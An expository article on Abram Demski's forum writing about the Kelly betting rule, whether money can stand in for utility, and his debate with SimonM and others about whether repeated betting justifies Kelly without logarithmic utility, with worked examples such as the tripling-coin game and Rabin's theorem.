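# Abram Demski on money, utility and Kelly betting

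## What does the Kelly rule tell a bettor to do?

The Kelly rule, or Kelly criterion, is a method for calculating how much to stake on a favourable bet. John Larry Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956, and some gamblers and investors still use it. A bettor who follows the rule stakes the fraction of the bankroll (the money available to bet) that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

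Between 2019 and 2021 Abram Demski, a decision theorist, wrote posts and comments about the Kelly rule on LessWrong, an online forum. He asked whether money can stand in for utility, the quantity that a rational agent maximises in standard decision theory, and whether the rule has any justification for people who do not value money logarithmically. SimonM, another writer on the forum, thought that it does, because bets repeat and winnings compound. The two agreed on the formula but disagreed about the reason for using it.

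### Expected utility and the logarithm

The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for choosing by this average. They assumed that a person's preferences meet four conditions, now called the VNM axioms. The person can compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B. Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% is the same in both cases. Anyone who meets these conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

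The theorem does not fix the shape of the utility function. Someone whose utility is linear in money maximises expected money, and so is indifferent between a sure $100 and an even chance of $50 or $150. Someone whose utility function is concave, so that each further dollar adds less than the one before, prefers the sure $100. Economists call this preference risk aversion. Demski wrote in *Weird Things About Money* (2020) that risk aversion is not irrational in itself, though people sometimes describe it that way. The axioms exclude only extreme attitudes, such as valuing a gamble between two prizes below the worse of them.

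Logarithmic utility is one concave function among many, and it goes back to Daniel Bernoulli's paper of 1738. The computer scientist Ben Lynn sets out the derivation in *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility*. Bernoulli assumed that a small gain in wealth, dx, brings a gain in utility that is proportional to dx and inversely proportional to the wealth x that the person already has:

dy = k · dx/x, and therefore y = k log x + c

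The constants don't affect any choice. Doubling one's wealth adds the same utility at every level of wealth, and halving it subtracts that same amount. Suppose a person with 100 ducats considers staking 50 of them on a fair coin at even money. The bet would leave them with either 150 or 50 ducats, which is worth the same to them as having 86.60 ducats for certain, so they should decline.

How much risk such a person accepts depends on their wealth. In one of Bernoulli's examples, a merchant named Caius has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea and a 5% chance of losing them. Insurance costs 800 rubles, though the average loss is 500. With logarithmic utility, Caius should buy it only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. An insurer with the same utility function should sell it only if they have at least about 14,243 rubles.

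### The formula

Textbooks and gamblers write the Kelly rule in several ways. Demski gave the version he found easiest to use in an addendum to his post *Kelly Bet or Update?* (2020), which he also published separately as *Calculating Kelly*. Let p be the probability of winning and r the gross payout, meaning the sum that comes back for each dollar staked, with the stake included. A bet that doubles the stake has r = 2. On average the bet breaks even when p = 1/r, and above that point the fraction of the bankroll to stake is

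f = (p − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r)

This is how far p lies above the break-even point, 1/r, as a fraction of the distance from there to certainty. If a winning bet doubles the stake and the chance of winning is 80%, the break-even point is 50%. Since 80% is three-fifths of the way from 50% to 100%, the bettor stakes three-fifths of the bankroll. The fraction staked never exceeds p, so stakes on long shots stay small however well they pay. For example, a 1% chance of multiplying the stake by 1,000 justifies betting a little over 0.9% of the bankroll. When p is below 1/r, the formula gives a negative number and the right stake is zero.

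Demski overlooked that last condition in his first example, a 12% chance of multiplying the stake by 3.7. He judged by eye that the Kelly stake was between a tenth and a half of the bankroll, but a commenter pointed out that the break-even probability is about 27%, so he should not bet at all.

*Rational Gambling*, a column in Communications of the ACM, gives the more usual form, p − q/b, where q is the probability of losing and b is the net winnings per dollar staked. The two forms are algebraically the same, since b = r − 1. In *The Kelly Criterion*, Lynn reads the fraction as the edge (the expected profit per dollar staked) divided by the odds. An even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an edge of 20 cents if the bettor picks heads. A 5-to-1 bet on a six has the same edge if the die is loaded to show a six 20% of the time. The Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll on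 the coin and 4% on the die, because the die bet loses much more often.

The formula follows from the logarithm in a few lines. A bettor with wealth W who stakes the fraction f has W(1 + (r − 1)f) after a win and W(1 − f) after a loss. The expected logarithm of wealth is

ln W + p ln(1 + (r − 1)f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to f at zero gives

p(r − 1) / (1 + (r − 1)f) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

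and solving for f gives (pr − 1)/(r − 1), which is Demski's expression with top and bottom multiplied by r. The term ln W dropped out on the way, so a rich bettor and a poor one stake the same share of what they have. And as f approaches 1 the last term falls without limit, which is why a Kelly bettor never risks everything on a bet that might lose.

Few people bet these amounts by instinct. Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training. The players had half an hour to bet at even money on a coin that came up heads 60% of the time, with winnings capped at $250. Lynn estimates that about 95% of them would have reached the cap by following the Kelly rule. Only 21% did, and 28% went bust.

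### The tripling-coin game

Demski's reply to SimonM, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), contains a game that shows what the rule gives up as well as what it gains. A player starts with $100 and bets on a fair coin 100 times. Heads returns three times the stake and tails loses it. The expected logarithm of the multiplier on a single flip is

½ ln(1 + 2f) + ½ ln(1 − f)

which is greatest at f = 1/4. The short formula agrees: (1/2 − 1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/4.

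A bettor who maximises expected money would instead stake the whole bankroll on every flip, because each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average and each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the last. Four ways of playing compare as follows.

| Share staked | After heads | After tails | Expected multiplier per flip | Typical multiplier per flip | Mean wealth after 100 flips | Typical wealth after 100 flips |
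|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | × 1 | × 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1/4 (Kelly) | × 1.5 | × 0.75 | 1.125 | about 1.06 | about $13 million | about $36,000 |
| 1/2 | × 2 | × 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | about $490 billion | $100 |
| Everything | × 3 | × 0 | 1.5 | 0 | about $4 × 10¹⁹ | $0 |

The typical outcome here is the median, which in this game is the wealth of a player who sees exactly 50 heads and 50 tails. Someone who bets half their money each time doubles it fifty times and halves it fifty times, ending with the original $100. The Kelly bettor gains 50% fifty times and loses 25% fifty times, which multiplies the bankroll by about 361.

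The mean behaves differently because good luck adds far more dollars than equally bad luck removes. Demski uses the player who stakes half as an example. This player finishes with $400 after 51 heads and 49 tails, and with $25 after 49 heads and 51 tails, which is just as likely. The average of the two is $212.50, well above the $100 that 50 heads and 50 tails would leave. Larger imbalances between heads and tails widen the gap. The player who stakes everything is the extreme case, with only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing with any money, but a sum in that one case so large that it produces the highest mean in the table.

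The Kelly bettor's results vary a good deal too. Each additional head in place of a tail doubles the final sum, so 55 heads leave the bettor with more than a million dollars and 45 heads with only about $1,100. The Kelly bettor has roughly a 4% chance of finishing below the original $100, compared with about 46% for the player who stakes half.

### Kelly's reason for the logarithm

This arithmetic fits a person with logarithmic utility, who would choose the Kelly stake because it maximises expected utility. Kelly himself rejected that explanation. In a sentence that Lynn quotes from the 1956 paper, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, he wrote that his reason "has nothing to do with the value function" a gambler attaches to money. He said he used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to it.

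The argument concerns the rate at which wealth grows. After n bets, wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by n factors, one for each bet. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term of such a sum converges to its expected value. Kelly defined the gain as the long-run average of log₂(final wealth/starting wealth) per bet. For a bettor who always stakes a fixed fraction, the gain almost surely equals the expected logarithm of a single bet's multiplier, so the same fraction maximises both. On the 60% coin, the best gain is about 0.029, or growth of 2.03% per bet. Kelly also proved that the best gain equals the rate at which a noisy communication channel carries information, hence his title.

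Kelly's reason for using the logarithm depends on the bettor reinvesting his winnings. Kelly mentioned a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. This man's winnings add up rather than multiply, so he has no reason to maximize the expected logarithm of his money. He does best by putting his dollar wherever the expected return is highest.

The best stake also depends on the bettor's goal. The column in Communications of the ACM considers a player who wants the best chance of doubling a bankroll by betting on a fair coin that pays $1.50 net for each dollar staked. The Kelly stake is one-sixth of the bankroll. If the player has only ten rounds, must stake a constant fraction and stops on reaching the target, the best fraction is about 0.67, four times the Kelly stake, and the player succeeds about 61% of the time. With 100 rounds, the best fraction falls to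 about 0.11, below the Kelly stake, and the chance of success rises to nearly 92%.

Kelly proved that his bettor's wealth will almost surely grow at the fastest long-run rate. His proof doesn't settle whether a person should want that when another strategy gives far higher expected wealth. Someone who maximises expected money could accept the proof and keep staking everything. SimonM held that repetition is the better way to understand the rule. Demski replied that nearly every argument for the rule assumes logarithmic utility, openly or not.

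### Who wrote what, and when

Demski's earliest contribution is a set of 2019 comments on *Meetup Notes: Ole Peters on ergodicity*, a Seattle discussion group's account of the physicist Ole Peters, who thinks decision-makers should average over time instead of over possibilities. Demski agreed that utility should be the logarithm of money but doubted much of Peters's reasoning. *Weird Things About Money* followed in 2020, and *Kelly Bet or Update?* was online by 8 November of that year. In the latter, Demski proposed that people who disagree should either place Kelly-sized bets or change their minds.

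The exchange with SimonM took about a week. Demski published *Calculating Kelly* on 22 February 2021. John Wentworth, another regular on the forum, commented that the form of the rule most worth remembering is "maximize expected log wealth". SimonM quoted that comment with approval in *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), whose title originally lacked the word "(just)". Demski answered at length in the comments, reusing passages from 2019 almost word for word. On 1 March he published an edited and extended version of his answer, which took the opposite position to SimonM's, as *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. On 12 March Raemon (2021) posted *Kelly Betting Discussion*, inviting forum members to a live conversation on 14 March with Demski, SimonM, lsusr and Bunthut.

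## Why did Demski think money behaves differently from utility?

In the first half of *Weird Things About Money*, headed "Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be logarithmic", Demski compared arguments for valuing every dollar equally with arguments for valuing money logarithmically, and found the logarithmic case stronger. In the second half, headed "Money wants to go negative, but can't", he discussed debt and the fact that a bettor can run out of money.

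### Arguments for valuing money linearly

Philosophers often defend the rules of probability and expected utility by showing how someone who breaks them loses money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of a dry day. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and return $1 whether or not it rains.

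Demski pointed out that such arguments treat money as if it were utility. Sixty cents is the right price for a 60% chance of $1 only if the buyer values money linearly or the sum is tiny compared with what they own. A person with logarithmic utility and $100 in total would pay only about $47 for a 60% chance of $100.

A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences in a similar way. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap around the circle and end up holding what they started with. Demski linked to work by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on the forum, who published a series of posts on these arguments in 2009. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong distinguished strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the victim to the same holdings, so the trader can run it repeatedly. A weak pump leaves the victim where they would have been without trading, minus the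 fee, but some of the lotteries may have paid out along the way. Armstrong concluded that only people who follow the VNM axioms are safe from both.

He then applied this reasoning to cash. Suppose one contract pays ¥20,000 if a coin lands heads and another pays ¥20,000 if it lands tails. Together they guarantee ¥20,000, and each is equally likely to pay, so each should trade at ¥10,000. If a risk-averse owner sells one for ¥9,000, a trader can buy it, buy the other at the market price, and make ¥1,000 without risk at the owner's expense. Armstrong therefore thought that people should value small, freely tradable gambles at their average payout. His *In conclusion* (2009) recommends using expected utility for nearly all decisions, "and sometimes expected money", but makes an exception for extreme events that a person will face only once.

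The argument works only if traders can cancel risks against each other. One of Armstrong's commenters described a contract that pays out if the summer is sunny. If everyone does better in a sunny summer, the buyer may find nobody willing to take the opposite side at an even price, and will want compensation for the risk. A commenter on Demski's post said that Armstrong seemed to need small, independent risks and a great many traders to share them. Demski agreed that the arguments were weak. Even where they work, they determine only the price at which to trade. A risk-averse person can insist on ¥10,000 for the contract and still prefer the cash.

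### Insurance and small stakes

Insurance gave Demski another argument for linear value. Take a log bettor (someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth) who has $100 and faces a 10% chance of losing $50. Without insurance, their expected utility is

0.9 ln 100 + 0.1 ln 50 = ln 93.30

so they will pay up to about $6.70 to be rid of the risk. The average loss is only $5. An expected-money maximiser will sell the cover for anything above $5 and can make as much as $1.70 on average. Money then flows, on average, from risk-averse people to risk-neutral ones, and one might expect risk aversion to disappear from the market. Demski raised this possibility and then rejected it, on the ground that Kelly bettors come to dominate a market in the long run.

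The insurer doesn't have to be risk-neutral, however. A log bettor with $10,000 will cover the same risk for any premium π that satisfies

0.9 ln(10,000 + π) + 0.1 ln(9,950 + π) > ln 10,000

which works out at about $5.01. A log bettor with only $100 would want at least $6.54, which leaves almost nothing for the two sides to gain from the deal. The wealthy insurer and the poor customer have the same utility function, but the insurer behaves almost exactly like an expected-money maximiser.

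The reason is that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For a gain or loss x that is small compared with wealth W,

ln(W + x) ≈ ln W + x/W − x²/(2W²)

The term x/W is linear in money. The next term, which produces the risk aversion, is x/(2W) times as large. For a $10 gain, that ratio is 5% for someone with $100 and 0.05% for someone with $10,000. As Kelly bettors get richer, they treat larger and larger sums almost linearly. Demski thought this explained why the case for linear value looks so persuasive. It is nearly right for most of the bets people meet, even if value is actually logarithmic.

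### Utility as rescaled money

Demski asked why anyone should trust arguments of this kind to show that people should maximise expected utility, if the same arguments fail to show that people should maximise expected money. He answered that utility is by definition the quantity for which the arguments work.

Suppose a log bettor with $100 is offered a fair coin flip that would leave them with either $50 or $200. The average is $125, so someone maximising expected money would accept. The log bettor is indifferent, because doubling and halving cancel out on a log scale. They don't maximise expected money, but their preferences satisfy every VNM axiom. The utility function that represents those preferences is a rescaling of money, the logarithm, and Demski counted that as a success for the axioms.

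One commenter objected that this leaves out the point of Kelly betting. One can always construct a utility function that produces a given way of betting, so finding one for Kelly bettors "isn't saying much". Kelly got his logarithm from compounding, so the case for his rule ought to weaken as fewer bets remain, until a person with one bet left maximises whatever utility they have. Someone with logarithmic utility, by contrast, bets the same fraction of their money whether one bet remains or a thousand.

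The commenter also applied Kelly's reasoning to utility itself. If a person is offered a series of bets that multiply their utility instead of their money, the growth argument implies that they should maximise the expected logarithm of utility, which for a log bettor is the logarithm of the logarithm of money. Someone inferring a Kelly bettor's utility function from their bets would therefore get different answers for different kinds of bet. Demski accepted this, and admitted that he had just constructed a utility function to fit the behaviour. He still thought it important that Kelly betting violates none of the axioms, because he hoped to reconcile the two theories. He was right that they are compatible, but that isn't a reason to value money logarithmically.

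### Debt and the limited bankroll

Dutch books and money pumps usually rest on a second assumption, that the victim has the money for every deal in the series the bookmaker proposes. Kelly's bettor has a finite bankroll and never risks all of it.

Real money fits neither assumption well. People can owe more than they own, but a lender can't be sure of collecting, since a borrower may go bankrupt, die or disappear. Demski wrote that if the economy were a computer program, debt would look like "a big hack". He suspected that debt would require changing Kelly betting in some way but didn't propose how. One option would be to measure wealth from the borrowing limit instead of from zero. In the tripling-coin game, a player with $100 who could borrow another $100 would then stake $50, a quarter of $200, and would treat owing $100 as ruin.

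Real people mostly want money for what it buys. If they could go into debt without limit or consequence, spending would no longer reduce what they could buy later, so they would have no reason to stop spending. Demski observed that theorists who equate money with utility don't run into this problem, because the people in their models value money for its own sake.

Demski also speculated about shortages of money. In the Great Depression, there were people who needed work and work that needed doing, but not enough money to bring them together, even though one might expect prices to adjust when money is scarce. He wondered whether reliable debt would cure such shortages, but said that he wasn't sure and had no real training in economics. A commenter explained that when there was less money in circulation, the wages workers were used to became too high. Workers refused lower pay, or weren't allowed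 to accept it, even when it would have bought more than their old wage. The commenter added that central banks know how to create money, but that getting the amount right is hard. Unlike the point about the limited bankroll, these remarks don't affect how much to stake on a bet.

### Does well-being rise with the logarithm of income?

By 2021 Demski's remaining case for the Kelly rule was that people's utility is roughly logarithmic in money, and the evidence he cited was two papers by the economists Stevenson and Wolfers. In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), they found that people in richer countries report higher well-being on average, with no income level above which the link disappears. In *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013), they tested the popular claim that money stops mattering once it covers basic needs. They found that well-being rises roughly in line with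 the logarithm of income among both rich and poor, between countries and within them.

Later studies of individuals mostly agree. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used more than a million reports from Americans of how they felt at the time. Well-being rose in a straight line with log income, as steeply above $80,000 as below. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that happiness levels off between $60,000 and $90,000, so Kahneman, Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They found the levelling off only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, happiness in this group stops rising at about $100,000, while among the happiest people it rises faster above that point. The straight line for the whole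 population is partly an average of curves that bend in opposite directions, so it may not describe any particular person.

A larger gap between these findings and Demski's premise is that the studies asked people how they felt, but a VNM utility function represents a person's choices between gambles. A step from 6 to 7 on a questionnaire may not be worth the same to someone as a step from 3 to 4. If each step up the scale took a larger real improvement than the last, reported well-being could follow the logarithm of income while utility rose in a straight line. The studies also compare the incomes of different people, whereas a bettor compares different levels of their own wealth.

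Demski noted in 2020 that people can care about others. If well-being is logarithmic in income, an extra dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income. A rich altruist can keep finding poorer people to give to, so money loses value to the altruist much more slowly than it would if their utility were logarithmic in their own wealth.

### Rabin's theorem

The way people bet is more direct evidence about their utility, and it fits a logarithm badly. In the comments on Demski's post, a user called gjm cited *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000), by the economist Matthew Rabin. Rabin had proved the relevant theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. It assumes only that a person maximises expected utility and has an increasing, concave utility function. If such a person turns down slightly favourable small bets at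 every level of wealth, they must also turn down large bets that almost anyone would take.

The table gives some of Rabin's examples, all of which are 50-50 bets. The last column, which isn't Rabin's, applies logarithmic utility to the same small bets. A log bettor accepts an even chance of losing L or gaining G when their wealth exceeds LG/(G − L).

| If a person always refuses to | they must also refuse to | A log bettor accepts the small bet with more than |
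|---|---|---|
| lose $10 or gain $10.10 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum | $1,010 |
| lose $100 or gain $105 | lose $2,000 or gain any sum | $2,100 |
| lose $100 or gain $110 | lose $1,000 or gain any sum | $1,100 |
| lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | lose $20,000 or gain any sum | $21,000 |

To see why, suppose someone refuses to risk $10 for an even chance of winning $11. The $11 is worth no more to them than the $10, so the dollars they might win are worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as the dollars they might lose. Because the utility function is concave, the last dollar they might win is worth at most 10/11 as much as the last dollar they might lose, and the two are $21 apart. If they keep refusing the bet as they get richer, the value of a dollar falls by at least this factor with every $21. By the time they are $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth at most about 1% of what it was.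 The total value of all further gains is therefore finite, and a large enough loss outweighs it.

A commenter doubted that anyone refuses such bets at every level of wealth, even with millions in the bank. Gjm replied with versions of the result that assume people refuse only below a certain level of wealth. If someone with less than $100,000 always refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $125, then at $90,000 they must refuse to risk $600 for an even chance of $36 billion. A forum post, *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, gives a similar example, in which Neville refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $50 or gain $55 whenever he has less than $20,000. With $15,000, he must then refuse to risk $1,500 for an even chance of $150,000.

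Other commenters looked for reasons unrelated to the value of money for refusing a small bet. Arranging a bet takes effort, and losing $10 may mean a trip to the cash machine. The person offering the bet may not pay, or may know something about the coin. These drawbacks matter a lot when the expected gain is five cents but hardly at all when it is thousands of dollars. One participant said that people who work in the stock market would write a program to accept every chance to turn $1,000 into $1,010.

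Such costs could explain why people with logarithmic utility turn down the smallest bets. They are a less convincing explanation for a case that Rabin took from the economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson's colleague refused an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200 but was willing to take 100 such bets together. A single bet gains $50 on average, and a log bettor with more than $200 would accept it. The package of 100 gains $5,000 on average and has a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. Rabin preferred to explain the pattern by loss aversion, the tendency to judge outcomes as changes from one's current position and to give more weight to losses than to gains.

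The theorem doesn't show that logarithmic utility is unreasonable, since a log bettor with normal savings accepts every small bet in the table. Rabin also thought that the diminishing utility of money probably explains much of people's caution about very large risks. Demski argued in 2020 that people "clearly act" as though money has diminishing utility, but much of that behaviour must have another cause.

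### Betting the Kelly amount or changing one's mind

In *Kelly Bet or Update?*, Demski tried to correct excessive caution in betting. His community already had a norm of "bet or update", under which two people who disagree should either bet on the question or, if they respect each other's judgement, move their probabilities until they agree. In practice they bet small amounts, which Demski thought was almost the same as not betting, so he wanted them to stake the Kelly amount. Anyone who declined would have to admit that their probability wasn't what they had said it was, or give a good reason why their utility isn't roughly logarithmic. He allowed that such reasons could exist, for example when a person needs a particular sum by a particular date, but doubted that they would justify the caution he saw.

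Demski admitted that betting this way with his own savings still seemed too risky. He suggested a separate fund of, say, $100, whose owner could withdraw winnings but never add money.

Many investors solve the same problem with fractional Kelly, which means staking a fixed share of the Kelly amount. Demski first argued that doubts about one's own judgement couldn't justify this. Suppose a bettor's model gives a horse an 85% chance of winning and the odds imply 80%. The Kelly stake is 25% of the bankroll. If the bettor is only 90% sure of the model and assumes the horse will lose if the model is wrong, the chance of winning falls to 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. That is below 80%, so they shouldn't bet at all, whereas fractional Kelly would still have them place a smaller bet.

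That calculation assumes that the horse can't win if the model is wrong. Liam Donovan, a commenter, suggested falling back on the market's probability instead. If the bettor gives weight x to their own probability p and the remaining weight to the market's probability m, the Kelly stake becomes

(xp + (1 − x)m − m) / (1 − m) = x · (p − m) / (1 − m)

which is exactly x times the original stake. With 90% weight on the model, the bettor's probability is 84.5% and the stake is 22.5% of the bankroll. Demski accepted the correction and added it to his post. He also drew an uncomfortable conclusion from it. Someone who bets a quarter of the Kelly amount is acting as if they trust their own view only 25% and the market's 75%, and Demski thought they should ask themselves whether they really believe that or are just afraid of losing.

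## Does betting repeatedly justify Kelly without logarithmic utility?

SimonM's *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* starts from what investors call variance drag, a loss that appears only when returns compound. If a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 1% each day, its average return is zero, but one rise and one fall leave an investor with 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999 of the starting sum. If the stock instead rises or falls by a fraction r each day, an investor loses r² of the investment after one rise and one fall, so doubling the size of the moves quadruples the loss.

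SimonM took a harsher example from Ole Peters's *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), in which a stock gains 50% or loses 40% each day with equal probability. Its average daily return is 5%. (SimonM wrote 10%, apparently forgetting to halve the sum.) But a gain and a loss together multiply the investment by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 days, $100 kept entirely in the stock becomes about $13,000 on average, while the typical investor has 52 cents.

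The remedy is to invest less. Someone who keeps 10% of their money in the stock, rebalancing every day, multiplies their wealth by 1.05 on a good day and by 0.96 on a bad day, so one of each multiplies it by 1.008. The Kelly share is 25%, which raises that figure to 1.0125.

SimonM also listed properties of the Kelly rule that can be stated without a utility function. The rule gives the fastest long-run growth and reaches a distant target soonest. Ziemba (2016), a finance scholar, counts both among its good properties, along with maximising the median. He also warns that it recommends extremely large bets when the short-term odds are very favourable. Another property on SimonM's list is that if X is the wealth produced by any other strategy and K the wealth produced by Kelly, the average of X/K is never above 1 in the long run.

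Someone who wants the most money on average has no reason to care about that last property, as a single flip of the tripling coin shows. A player who stakes all of their $100 ends with either $300 or nothing, and a Kelly bettor ends with $150 or $75. The ratio of the first player's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is 2 or 0, so it averages exactly 1. Yet the first player's expected wealth is $150 and the Kelly bettor's is $112.50.

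SimonM was writing for people who don't already know what they want to maximise. He accepted that Kelly bettors maximise logarithmic utility, and thought the two descriptions were equivalent. He wrote that he had no real sense of his own utility function, but knew he wanted to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin. John Wentworth objected that repetition isn't enough, because the returns must also multiply. Many high-frequency traders exploit opportunities of limited size and couldn't bet twice as much if they had twice the money, like the man in Kelly's example who can bet only a dollar a week.

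### Repetition and expected money

Demski first took on a cruder argument than SimonM's. Some people think that maximising expected money is right for one bet and that the Kelly rule corrects it for a long series. Let S₁ and S₂ be the amounts by which a strategy multiplies the bankroll x in two independent rounds. Then

E[S₁ · S₂ · x] = E[S₁] · E[S₂] · x

The bettor maximises the expected total by making each factor as large as possible, however many rounds there are. An expected-money maximiser who would go all in on one favourable bet should therefore go all in on every bet in the series.

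A commenter on *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* claimed that Kelly also gives the highest mean wealth over enough bets. Demski replied with a double-or-nothing bet that wins 80% of the time. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 each round. The Kelly stake is 60% of the bankroll, which multiplies it by 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. Starting from $100, the all-in player expects $256 after two rounds and the Kelly bettor about $185. After ten rounds the expected sums are about $11,000 and $2,200, although the all-in player has an 89% chance of having lost everything by then.

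The commenter thought that this ignored ruin, which becomes certain if the betting never stops. Demski pointed out that the figure of 1.6 already includes the 20% chance of losing everything. Nobody can bet infinitely often, and going all in has the higher expected payoff for any finite number of rounds. Another participant pointed out that the answer depends on whether you take the limit or the average first. The expected payoff after n rounds is proportional to 1.6ⁿ, which grows without limit, but the payoff from an endless game is zero with probability 1, so its expected value is zero.

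Demski called all-in betting crazy. He concluded that anyone who rejects it over many rounds doesn't have linear utility, and so has no reason to maximise expected money on a single bet either. This refutes the crude argument but not SimonM's claim, since he had offered repetition as a way for people to discover that their utility isn't linear.

### Typical outcomes

The usual derivation of the Kelly rule assumes that the share of winning bets will equal the probability of winning, and finds the best stake for that case. Demski objected that although the share converges, the number of wins doesn't. His example of the player who stakes half showed that the effects of one extra head and one extra tail don't cancel in the mean.

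More flips make this worse. The number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5 in 100 flips, and from 5,000 by about 50 in 10,000 flips. The second deviation is only half a percentage point, but for the player who stakes half, each head in place of a tail multiplies the final sum by four, so fifty extra heads multiply it by about 10³⁰.

In the comments on SimonM's post, Wentworth gave a better version of the argument. By the central limit theorem, the logarithm of wealth after n bets is roughly n times the expected log return, with an error that becomes small compared with n. Someone who wants the highest median outcome, or the highest outcome at any other fixed quantile (a position in the ranking from worst to best), should therefore bet the Kelly amount in the long run. Demski called this argument reasonable but said it should carry a warning, because it leaves out the outcomes that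 matter most to someone maximising an expectation.

By the time he wrote his own post he had become more critical. A person who maximises the median doesn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. If they instead maximise a low quantile, such as the worst 2%, and a project has an unavoidable 10% chance of total failure, every plan looks equally bad at that quantile, so they have no reason to improve the other 90%. Demski had made a similar point in his 2019 comments on *Meetup Notes*, where he compared a certain $100 with a gamble that has a 60% chance of paying $100 and a 40% chance of getting the person killed. Both have a median of $100, so a median maximiser is indifferent between them, in violation of the VNM axioms. If the same choice comes up twice, they prefer the certain $100 both times, because the chance of surviving the gamble twice is only 36%.

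One commenter answered that these objections apply to people who pick one quantile, whereas the Kelly rule maximises every quantile at once. Demski replied that if this were exactly true, nobody would need to argue about utility. A strategy that is at least as good at every quantile, and better at some, has higher expected utility for anyone who prefers more money to less. But after any finite number of rounds, some quantile corresponds to winning every bet, and the all-in player does best at that quantile.

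The tripling-coin game shows how large the exception is. Over 100 flips, a player who stakes half their money each time finishes ahead of a Kelly bettor who sees the same flips if at least 59 come up heads, which has about a 4% chance of happening. Over 1,000 flips, the player needs 585 heads, and the chance is less than one in ten million. For each quantile, there is a number of flips after which Kelly beats the half-stake player, but no number is enough for every quantile. Another commenter thought the remaining exceptions wouldn't matter to people whose utility has an upper limit. That is plausible if typical winnings leave them well short of the limit, but it still relies on an assumption about utility.

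Demski found the idea of ignoring extremely improbable outcomes attractive. It would dispose of puzzles like Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. He couldn't find an acceptable general principle behind it, so he argued indirectly that our preferences must be closer to logarithmic than linear, because Kelly betting looks sensible to us and all-in betting doesn't. This argument is reasonable but limited, since many other concave functions would also fit those judgments.

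### Time averages

Peters offers a more ambitious defence. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible states (the ensemble average). In the gamble that gains 50% or loses 40%, wealth isn't ergodic, because the average across many players rises while almost every player's wealth falls. Peters thinks the ensemble average suits an insurer with thousands of policies running at once, but that an individual should look at the average over time because they live through only one sequence of events.

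Wealth that keeps growing has no long-run average, so Peters transforms it into something that does. He averages the change in wealth when gains and losses are additive, and the growth rate when they are multiplicative. Maximising the average growth rate leads to the Kelly stake. He presents this as a way to do without utility functions.

Demski's first response, in 2019, was that Peters had assumed what he wanted to prove, since maximising the expected growth rate is the same as maximising expected log wealth. After reading further, Demski added a second, kinder comment, because he now thought Peters was working out the decision theory that frequentists had never had. Frequentists define a probability as the share of times something happens in an endless series of repetitions, whereas Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and average over the possibilities they consider open.

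The theory also has the problems of frequentism. A person must decide which endless series their one decision belongs to, and the average over that series may not converge. Averaging over real time doesn't help, because everyone eventually dies and loses all their money. One participant in the 2019 discussion saw no need for a new theory, because standard methods for decisions in several stages, which go back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s, already give the right answer when applied to the actual problem. Demski largely agreed, but he still found the all-in behaviour of a linear bettor "viscerally wrong" and wanted to see what a theory without it would look like.

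His main objection in 2021 was to the choice of what to average. He illustrated it with the St Petersburg lottery, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every tail. The expected prize is infinite, though few people would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli avoided the paradox by taking the logarithm of money. Peters reached the same formula from growth rates and said he had eliminated arbitrary utility functions. But a growth rate depends on the ratio of successive sums rather than their difference, and Demski called that "a sneaky way to take the logarithm".

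A commenter on Demski's post defended Peters by saying that Peters maximises total wealth as time goes to infinity, and that the growth rate follows from this. Demski answered that wealth doesn't converge to anything, so "maximise wealth in the limit" has no meaning until someone chooses a quantity that does converge. He worried there might be several such quantities, but had no example.

In the tripling-coin game, the average ratio of each round's wealth to the last converges to 1.25 for a player who always stakes half and to 1.125 for the Kelly bettor. Kelly comes out ahead only if one averages the logarithms of the ratios. A defender can reply that the logarithms add up to the total growth of wealth and the plain ratios don't. That is a good reason to use logarithms to measure long-run growth, but it doesn't show that long-run growth is what a person should want.

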